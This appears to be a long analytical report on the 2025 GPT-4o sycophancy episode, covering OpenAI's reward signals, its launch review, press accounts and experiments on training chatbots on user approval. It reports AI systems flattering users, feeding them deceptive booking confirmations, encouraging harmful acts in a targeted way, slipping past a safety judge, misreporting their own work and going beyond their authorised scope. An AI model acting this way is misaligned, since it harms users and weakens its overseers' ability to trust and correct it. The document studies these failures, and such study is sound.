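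Praise is arguably an easy goal, because a model can add it to almost any reply, while useful criticism requires finding what is wrong. If this was true of GPT-4o, a ratings signal with a modest weight could have had more influence than its weight suggests. The NVIDIA experiments used small models and goals such as correct mathematics within a length limit, so they show only that a signal's influence can differ from its weight. A version of their threshold would suit the sycophancy case by counting a thumbs-up only for answers that had already met a standard for accuracy. OpenAI has not said whether it used any such condition.

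### What OpenAI did not disclose

Neither explanation gives the weights on the reward signals before or after the update. Neither describes what the primary reward signal contains, so readers can't tell whether agreement with the Model Spec was part of it or a separate and perhaps minor item. OpenAI also left out how it turned ratings into scores, how much more sycophantic the model became by any measure, and which changes "among others" covered.

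The most serious omission is an ablation, a training run that repeats the update with one change left out. In the worked example, the three changes contributed equally. Suppose instead that the ratings signal cut the margin for candour by 0.65, while memory and fresher data cut it by 0.05 each. The final margin would still be −0.15 and the flattering answer would still appear 67.9% of the time. Users would notice no difference, and OpenAI's hedged account would fit both cases. An ablation would distinguish them. If the contributions were equal, leaving out any one change would reduce flattery to 37.8%. If they were unequal, leaving out the ratings signal would reduce it to 7.6%, while leaving out memory would reduce it only to 62.2%.

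OpenAI may already have had some of the models needed for this comparison. It tests adjustments separately, so at some point it probably had models with one change each, and it could have tested those for sycophancy after the rollback. If the three changes contributed equally, each of these models would give the flattering answer 14.8% of the time. In the unequal case, the model with the ratings signal would give it 56.2% of the time, and the other two would each give it 6.0% of the time. OpenAI published no such figures, but its 2 May explanation appeared only four days after the rollback began, which left little time for new training runs.

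Each reward signal could also be tested without retraining, by comparing its scores for pairs of answers that differ only in how flattering they are. OpenAI did something similar in 2026, when its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures. It found one reward signal that scored answers containing those words above otherwise similar answers, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company then removed that signal from training. Flattery is harder to detect than the word "goblin", but the method would be the same, and neither explanation from 2025 mentions such a check.

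### What a company's own account can establish

Willison, who had called the first explanation "relatively thin", was delighted with the second and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. The comparison is fair for the sequence of events and the review process, but in a good outage postmortem engineers can usually point to a fault they have reproduced. Mowshowitz similarly thought that OpenAI had given good information about the decision to release the update, but much less about how the sycophancy had got into the model.

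OpenAI's account is strong evidence of how it trained the model, because the company knows what went into the training and its admission that it rewarded users' approval shortly before the model began flattering people reflects badly on it. The rollback also served as a crude experiment. OpenAI reported more balanced behaviour after restoring the previous version, which indicates that the cause was somewhere in the package of changes and not, for instance, in a change in what users were asking.

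OpenAI's explanation is weaker evidence about which part of the update was responsible. The company could sincerely believe that the ratings amplified the shift because they are the obvious explanation, and researchers had long warned about training on user approval. Nearly all outsiders who repeat the claim rely on the same few sentences, so they add no independent support. The explanation also cannot settle the company's motives. Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in the field believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only after the complaints. He disagrees and attributes the episode to mistakes in training and evaluation, partly because people who train models' behaviour at several companies told him that they were not thinking about increasing user retention.

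OpenAI's later work is consistent with the diagnosis but does not confirm it. For GPT-5, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to the model's system card, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. A direct penalty like this should work whatever caused the problem. In the worked example, adding 0.75 back to the margin for candour returns the flattering answer to 4.7%, whichever changes had reduced the margin.

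## How the update passed review

OpenAI released the sycophantic model after several checks meant to stop a bad update. In its explanation of 2 May 2025, the company gave more detail about the decision to release the model than about the training, and admitted that the launch was "the wrong call".

### The checks

OpenAI treats its offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model is. The April candidate's scores "generally looked good", including those on behaviour. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. OpenAI's list of checks also leaves out the Model Spec prompts it had announced in February. If it ran them, it did not report the result.

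OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm done by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. So even if OpenAI had measured a rise in sycophancy, that probably would not have automatically blocked the April update.

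The expert spot check came closest to testing the model against the Spec. OpenAI describes the checkers as experienced model designers who have "internalized the Model Spec" and who consider, among other things, whether replies fit its values. Some of them reported that the April model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but OpenAI had not told its testers to look for it, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

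In the A/B test, the users who tried the candidate seemed to like it. One measure was their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the update had added to training as a reward. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether it earns them with better answers or with flattery.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update, despite its good scores, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched it because of the positive signals from users.

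### How much the testers' doubts should have counted

An example with invented numbers shows the flaw in that reasoning. Suppose one candidate in ten is badly sycophantic. Users like 90% of the sycophantic candidates and 60% of the others, so a good A/B result multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 1.5. Experts feel that something is off with 70% of the sycophantic candidates and 15% of the others, so their doubts multiply the odds by about 4.7. If the two results are otherwise independent, a candidate that users like and experts doubt has a 44% chance of being sycophantic. The good A/B result alone raises the chance from 10% to 14%, because flattery helps produce such results, so it does not offset the experts' doubts.

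The best defence of OpenAI's decision is that expert testers may object to most updates. If they felt that something was off with 60% of ordinary candidates, their doubts would be weak evidence of a problem, and the same calculation would give 16%. OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The company concluded that it should be "critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing".

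### What employees told the New York Times

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported details that OpenAI had left out. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, then narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version that staff came to call HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

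Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the spot check. The team found that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validated users too readily, in over-the-top language, and it opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The reporters wrote that "performance metrics won out over vibes".

In this account, the metric that mattered most was the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had previously worked at the consumer companies Dropbox and Instacart, and he told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Colleagues who cared more about impressive research found this controversial. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure.

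The people behind these claims differ a good deal in what they could know and what they risked by talking.

| Claim | Who told the Times |
|---|---|
| OpenAI began tracking usage in early 2023, against some internal resistance | Nick Turley, by name |
| Strange emails from users in March alerted the leadership | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, by name |
| Users preferred HH and returned to it more often | Four employees, unnamed |
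| HH felt off to Model Behavior | One member of the team, unnamed |
| The team opened a Slack channel about sycophancy | Three employees, unnamed |
| Metrics decided the launch | No source given |

The named witnesses mostly supply background, and the account of the launch itself comes from people who spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs. That account is still fairly solid, because several employees support its central points. OpenAI had also admitted six months earlier that test results were good, that experts were uneasy, and that it had launched the update based on users' responses. Neither account names the person who made the final decision or gives the size of HH's advantage in return visits.

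OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the Times describes a team that had identified the problem by name and set up a place to discuss it. Both can be true if the discussion happened outside the formal test. If the people who decided on the launch heard about that discussion, though, "slightly off" understates what they were told. A complaint that the model broke a rule in the company's own Model Spec should have been harder to overrule than a vague unease about tone.

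### Warnings before April

In March, weeks before HH, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman passed the emails to a few lieutenants. Kwon said that this "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company had not seen before.

The same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research on how ChatGPT affects its users' emotional wellbeing. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a correlation, and lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers wanted to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard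 to press the product team. They also report that some colleagues thought the study too small and loosely designed. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August.

OpenAI also had few ways to see the problem in its own data. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built one in 2022.

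Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, she found that OpenAI's technology sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicide with disturbing, detailed guidance. Her evidence supports the claim that the company knew about the general danger of chatbots built to keep people coming back, but it doesn't directly show what anyone knew about HH.

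The March emails arrived before HH existed, so they concern earlier versions of GPT-4o. An A/B test compares a candidate with the model users already have. If that model already flattered people, a slightly more flattering candidate would look less alarming to staff and might well please users.

The rollback involved the same trade-off. The restored March version, which staff called GG, was sycophantic too, but according to the Times, OpenAI kept it because going back to an older model would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI told users on 2 May that they had a version with "more balanced responses", which was probably true compared with HH. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The Times does not link most of these cases to a particular version, and the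 crises may have had other causes, so we can't use them to work out how much harm restoring GG caused.

### The dispute over engagement

Critics argue that none of this was an accident. In an earlier Times article by Hill, excerpted by Longreads (2025), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what a human slowly going insane looks like to a corporation and answered, "It looks like an additional monthly user." The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* cites the Times's finding that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to raise interaction.

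The Times investigation describes a company that "turned a dial" that raised usage, and it reports that return visits helped HH win. It also reports that OpenAI's teams blamed the training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Liked answers and return visits are different measurements, and no source in the investigation claims that OpenAI used return visits as a reward in training.

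OpenAI's fullest reply came on 4 August 2025 in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, which said, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." The company said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It described the April model as "sometimes saying what sounded nice instead of what was actually helpful", and said it had since changed how it uses feedback.

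On the same page, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, gave the Times nearly the same sentence, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". OpenAI rejects time spent as a goal, but this denial doesn't cover return visits, which HH won partly on and which OpenAI openly counts as a sign of quality. A return rate cannot distinguish usefulness from flattery, because people come back for both.

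Comments from staff at the time support the narrower claim that nobody set out to make the model flatter users. Model trainers told Lambert that they were not thinking about retention, though this account is second-hand, and the people who adjust training may not be the ones who choose between finished candidates. In a podcast remark about a badly balanced signal, Mark Chen also treated the flattery as a mistake.

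But a company can end up with a flattering model without wanting one. Suppose usefulness and flattery vary independently across five candidate models, each following a normal distribution with the same spread, and both raise the return rate equally. The candidate with the highest return rate will, on average, be about 0.8 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. This would happen even if training had never used thumbs-up ratings. The evidence for this kind of selection is good, because OpenAI admits that positive signals from users decided the launch, and four employees say which signal stood out.

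The evidence that OpenAI deliberately traded users' welfare for growth is weaker and comes mostly from later. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer new version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This makes the August statement look incomplete, but it is evidence of what the company wanted in October, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and not of what the people who approved HH had in mind in April.

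Total usage doesn't isolate the effect of HH either. In August 2025, Turley announced that ChatGPT was on track for 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March (quoted in Willison, 2025). That period includes both the four days of HH and the return to GG, and ChatGPT was already growing quickly before HH launched.

Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI will accept lower usage. It withdrew HH within days, though by then its most vocal users hated it. In March 2026 it indefinitely postponed the erotic conversations for adults that Altman had promised. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) attributes the delay to internal objections about safety and mental health, errors in age verification and a change in business priorities, so caution was at most part of the reason.

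### What OpenAI promised

The explanation of 2 May ends with a list of changes to the release process:

- OpenAI would approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it.
- In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before release.
- Spot checks and interactive testing would count for more in the final decision.
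- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy to the deployment process.
- It would measure better how well models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

In its first and most far-reaching promise, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A ...". Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped HH in April.

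Some of OpenAI's other commitments are easy to check. It tested GPT-5 for sycophancy before releasing it in August 2025, and it published its evaluation of Model Spec compliance in March 2026. Its communication has also changed. In April 2025 users got a short release note about subtle changes, but in October 2026 OpenAI published a safety card with an update to two existing models. The card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on mental health, hallucination, deceptive interactions with users, and performance in cases that users had flagged. OpenAI planned an alpha phase only for "some cases", so that commitment would be hard to break. It is difficult to judge from outside whether spot checks now carry more weight, since they leave little public trace unless a launch goes wrong.

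### GPT-6.1 Astra as a test of the main promise

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal testing. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

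The decision resembles the one OpenAI got wrong in 2025. The new model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. OpenAI's May 2025 list of possible reasons to block a launch included deception, and this time the company did block one.

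The GPT-6.1 case is weaker evidence for the promise about qualitative signals. Tests had measured GPT-6.1's faults, whereas HH passed its tests and only the people who talked to it found a problem. A company can learn to act on bad scores and still overrule testers who say a model feels wrong. No public case shows OpenAI stopping a launch because of testers' impressions when the scores were good.

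OpenAI also had other reasons to be strict by then. In July 2026 its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and OpenAI wrote in September that it had since strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. In a safety overview that month, it also advertised the earlier GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, so releasing a successor that did worse would have been awkward. The decision fits the 2025 commitment, but the July incident may explain it just as well.

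OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after giving up on GPT-6.1, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether a model hides obstacles that stopped it from finishing a task. In a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

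One of OpenAI's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 was how the model reported its work. OpenAI released a model with a known regression on a closely related behaviour, and disclosed it. The regression was measured against GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-6.1's fault remained. OpenAI may have judged the remaining problem small enough to allow the release. In 2025 it promised to treat such faults as blocking concerns, but it didn't say how bad a fault has to be, so the company decides each time. Mowshowitz also gives a reason to doubt the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and he expects evaluations to become more misleading as this increases.

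## Experiments that train models on user approval

OpenAI published no ablation of the April update, so the best evidence on OpenAI's explanation comes from studies that trained or tested other models. The explanation requires that people rate agreeable answers more highly, that training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and that this happens even when other reward signals discourage agreement. Experiments show clearly that training on approval can make a model sycophantic. How strongly ordinary ratings favour agreement is less settled, and there is little research on what happens when approval competes with a written rule.

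### What raters reward

In the Anthropic study *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, in Meta's LLaMA 2.

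All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked at the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, HH-RLHF, in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts people's choices from those features:

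p(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply people chose. But its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points (a weight of roughly 0.24). Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal.

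Such figures are hard to interpret because agreement is often the right response. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They had a language model judge whether each claim a user made was valid and rate the reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The model matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items. They ran the model on three collections of human preferences and counted how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one.

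| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties are the most common outcome in every dataset, and the preference for agreement is often largest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

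Their Chatbot Arena data, which most resemble ChatGPT's ratings, suggest the opposite. People on Chatbot Arena vote on answers to questions they typed themselves, much as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. On Chatbot Arena the gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points to 16.3.

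This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but doesn't confirm it. The datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions to raters and the models that wrote the replies.

Raters can also fail to notice that an agreeable answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues generated convincing replies that endorsed 266 misconceptions and compared them with replies that corrected the user. The preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and because they did not hold the false beliefs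 themselves, they had less reason than a real user to welcome agreement.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which tested a mechanism close to OpenAI's. They trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeated the work on Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

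The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without needing two answers to the same prompt. Thumbs data rates answers one at a time, so KTO avoids the difficulty Lambert raised about learning from it. In most settings another copy of Llama played the user and scored each conversation from 1 to 10. The best sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained on those, collected new conversations from the updated model, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

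The experiments used four kinds of conversation, built from about 128,000 opening prompts. Some simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft. Some asked for a booking, and the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Others asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and the rest asked about politics.

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. A simulated pharmacist with a lottery addiction said she was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell for gambling money. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to "keep a close eye on the inventory" so nobody would notice. In the booking conversations, the model learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. In the political conversations, it agreed with users even on extreme views.

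These results partly follow from how the researchers set up the ratings. They told the rater that a user tempted to overspend "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", so it would reward encouragement. They also concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for risky choices to reliably lead to happier users. But the setup did not determine how quickly a safety-trained model would abandon its training. KTO finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's answers, and the starting model rarely wrote replies of this kind outside the conversations about risky choices.

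In their most important experiment, they no longer assumed that every user rewards bad advice. They gave the therapy chatbot a mixture of users, each with a short profile, and most of these users rated honest advice well. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and give it to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a small minority can be enough. Suppose that flattering a susceptible user raises the rating by 0.5 and flattering anyone else lowers it by 0.3. If the model cannot tell users apart, flattery raises the average rating only when susceptible users make up more than 37.5% of the total, since 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.3 × 0.625. If it can tell them apart, it can raise the average by flattering only the susceptible ones, however few they are.

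The clue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage users who liked red. In another, the opening messages were identical, and the model had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

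Williams and colleagues also ran the Anthropic team's published sycophancy tests and a standard test for toxic language. Scores often barely moved, even when every user in training rewarded harm. When only 2% did, scores matched the original model's. So even if OpenAI had required a standard sycophancy test, the test might not have caught a model that had learned to please a minority of users.

### When optimising harder reduces sycophancy

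Optimising against human preferences does not always produce more flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's preference model with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the preference model selects the one it scores highest. A larger N therefore means stronger optimisation without any change to the model that writes. As N rose to 32, the selected answers conformed less often to the user's view on factual questions and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model more often repeated the user's mistakes and gave biased feedback on the user's work.

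A more direct contradiction came from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They asked the open model OpenChat-3.5 to comment on poems, sometimes adding that the user really liked the poem and sometimes that the user really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each comment was more positive than one written without a hint. The positivity gap is how much more often this happened when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it, and it measures how far the model's opinion follows the user's. The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored the hint and 100 points for one that only echoed the user.

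The researchers used two open reward models to pick the answers. As N rose, the gap widened with UltraRM, tested on 300 poems, but clearly narrowed with Starling-RM, tested on 100. Harder optimisation against Starling-RM therefore made the feedback less sycophantic.

Papadatos and Freedman offer two explanations for the Starling result. Starling-RM was trained only on synthetic preferences, while UltraRM was trained on a mixture of human and synthetic ones, so human raters may reward flattery more than AI raters do. Or Starling-RM may have been too small to learn that raters like flattery, since it had 7 billion parameters and UltraRM had 13 billion. Because the two reward models differ in both size and training data, the experiment does not show which explanation is right. Papadatos and Freedman also note that the language model that generated Starling's preferences itself tended toward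 sycophancy.

Starling-LM is OpenChat-3.5 trained further by reinforcement learning with Starling-RM as the reward model, and it was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. The same reward model therefore seemed to reduce sycophancy when used to select answers but increase it when used for training. The comparison used 100 poems, so the small increase could be noise.

The formula that Shapira and colleagues start from, in which a larger β means stronger optimisation, shows how reward models can differ in this way. Let q be the share of the model's answers that are sycophantic. Differentiating with respect to β gives

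dq/dβ = q(1 − q)(A − B),

where A is the average reward of the model's sycophantic answers and B is the average reward of its other answers. More optimisation produces more sycophancy exactly when A is larger than B. UltraRM evidently scored the flattering comments on poems higher on average, and Starling-RM scored them lower.

The same calculation applies to a signal that developers add to an existing reward. If the total reward is r₁ + wr₂, raising the weight w increases sycophancy whenever r₂ is higher on average for sycophantic answers, even if r₁ strongly favours candour. The averages are over answers the model actually writes, so the effect of thumbs-up ratings depends on the model as well as the raters. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.0475 for a model that flatters 5% of the time and 0.25 for one that flatters half the time, so the same new signal moves the second model about five times as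 fast at first.

### How sycophantic models are before anyone rates them

The share of sycophantic answers a model gives when reinforcement learning begins depends on its earlier training. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at that point. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined this further in three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

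The researchers ran three tests at every stage. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The Perez test, named after an earlier study, measures how often the model sides with a user's stated opinion; a score of 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and counts replies that validate the user, avoid clear guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

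| Test | Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
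| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was about 0.3 points. Training on example answers raised sycophancy far more on ELEPHANT, the test closest to the April complaints, adding 27 to 35 points.

The researchers also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They compared the models' internal activity on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to the same questions, and used the average difference as a "direction" for sycophancy. Adding this direction to SmolLM3's activity raised its sycophancy score on test prompts from 23 to 49.5 out of 100, though doing the same to OLMo 3 barely changed its score. They then measured how far each training dataset lay along the direction. Example answers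 and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many example answers, and for every model the four highest-scoring datasets were all example answers.

The average is a questionable measure for preference data, though, because preference training works on the contrast between the chosen and the rejected reply. Yang and colleagues report that the chosen replies scored higher on sycophancy in all three model families. Frontier models that had already been through preference training also wrote a sizeable part of the example answers, so some of the sycophancy in those examples may have come from the approval used to train the earlier models.

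For the April update, the study mainly shows that approval is not the only possible cause of sycophancy. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in a final stage of reinforcement learning that used no ratings and rewarded only answers a program could check. This makes OpenAI's mention of fresher data look more plausible as an explanation, since a change in example answers could have changed GPT-4o's behavior substantially by itself.

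But the study explains how models become sycophantic, while OpenAI had to explain why one version flattered users more than the previous one. A training stage that contributes little to the overall level of sycophancy in three open models could still cause a sudden rise in another model if its developers changed the reward.

### Written rules against an approval reward

None of these teams ran the experiment closest to OpenAI's case, which would score the same answers for compliance with a written rule and for user approval, then vary the weight given to each score. Several did combine written text with a reward, and their results suggest what might happen when a written rule conflicts with a reward.

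Williams and colleagues came nearest to testing written rules against user approval. Before each round of training, they had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and veto those it judged harmful, however well users had rated them. In one version, the judge used a list of principles modelled on a constitution, the kind of written rules Anthropic uses in training. In another, they put the vetoed replies back into training as examples of what to avoid. A veto gives a rule more power than OpenAI's weighted score does, because no amount of user approval can outweigh it.

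The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was reliable or clearly better than the rest. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge caught most of the bad replies, but the model kept learning from borderline ones that passed. In the booking conversations, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed this, even though its instructions explicitly said that hiding errors from the user was deception.

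Mixing in ordinary safety training helped even less. The researchers filled up to 75% of the training data with examples from two public safety datasets, but harmful advice in the therapy setting hardly declined. The models scored better on the public benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would have thought the problem was solved.

Telling the trained model to examine its motives in a private scratchpad before replying did not help either. In an extreme test, the user's profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, usually with the rationale that it was for the user's own good. This shows that reasoning alone can fail to undo what a model has learned from a reward. It does not test deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for its reasoning models, because nobody had taught this model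 a written policy to reason about.

Written text had more effect when it changed the reward itself. Sharma and colleagues began every conversation they gave to Claude 2's preference model with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The preference model then picked less sycophantic answers, but it still fell far short of a judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, selecting the best of 4,096 answers with the ordinary preference model left about 75% sycophantic, against about 25% with the ideal judge.

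A rule can also reward flattery by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that they had screened as likely to favour agreement. They asked Claude Opus to write a judge's scoring guide for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value they also wrote a guide that favoured the opposite, and they trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on one guide at a time.

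After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the attractive values agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts, and those trained on the opposites on 36.93%. With a neutral guide, the rate was 37.89%. The 2.95-point gap between the attractive values and their opposites is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions, so the result shows that badly worded guides can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how common such guides are.

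The result makes it more plausible that scoring GPT-4o's answers against the Model Spec, which also asks for warmth, rewarded some agreement.

The most encouraging result involves no written rule. Papadatos and Freedman trained a small classifier, on about 400 examples, to read sycophancy from the internal activity of a reward model, and subtracted its score from the reward:

new reward = R − λS.

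Here R is the original reward, S the sycophancy score and λ a weight. The researchers set λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward across a typical set of answers. Even with this smaller influence, selecting answers with the new reward reduced sycophancy, whereas selecting with UltraRM alone had increased it. A penalty of this kind can therefore offset a reward that favours flattery, and OpenAI says its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check in roughly this way. The researchers tested the penalty only by selecting among finished answers, and a model trained against such a classifier might learn to flatter in ways the classifier cannot detect.

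### Profiles and memory

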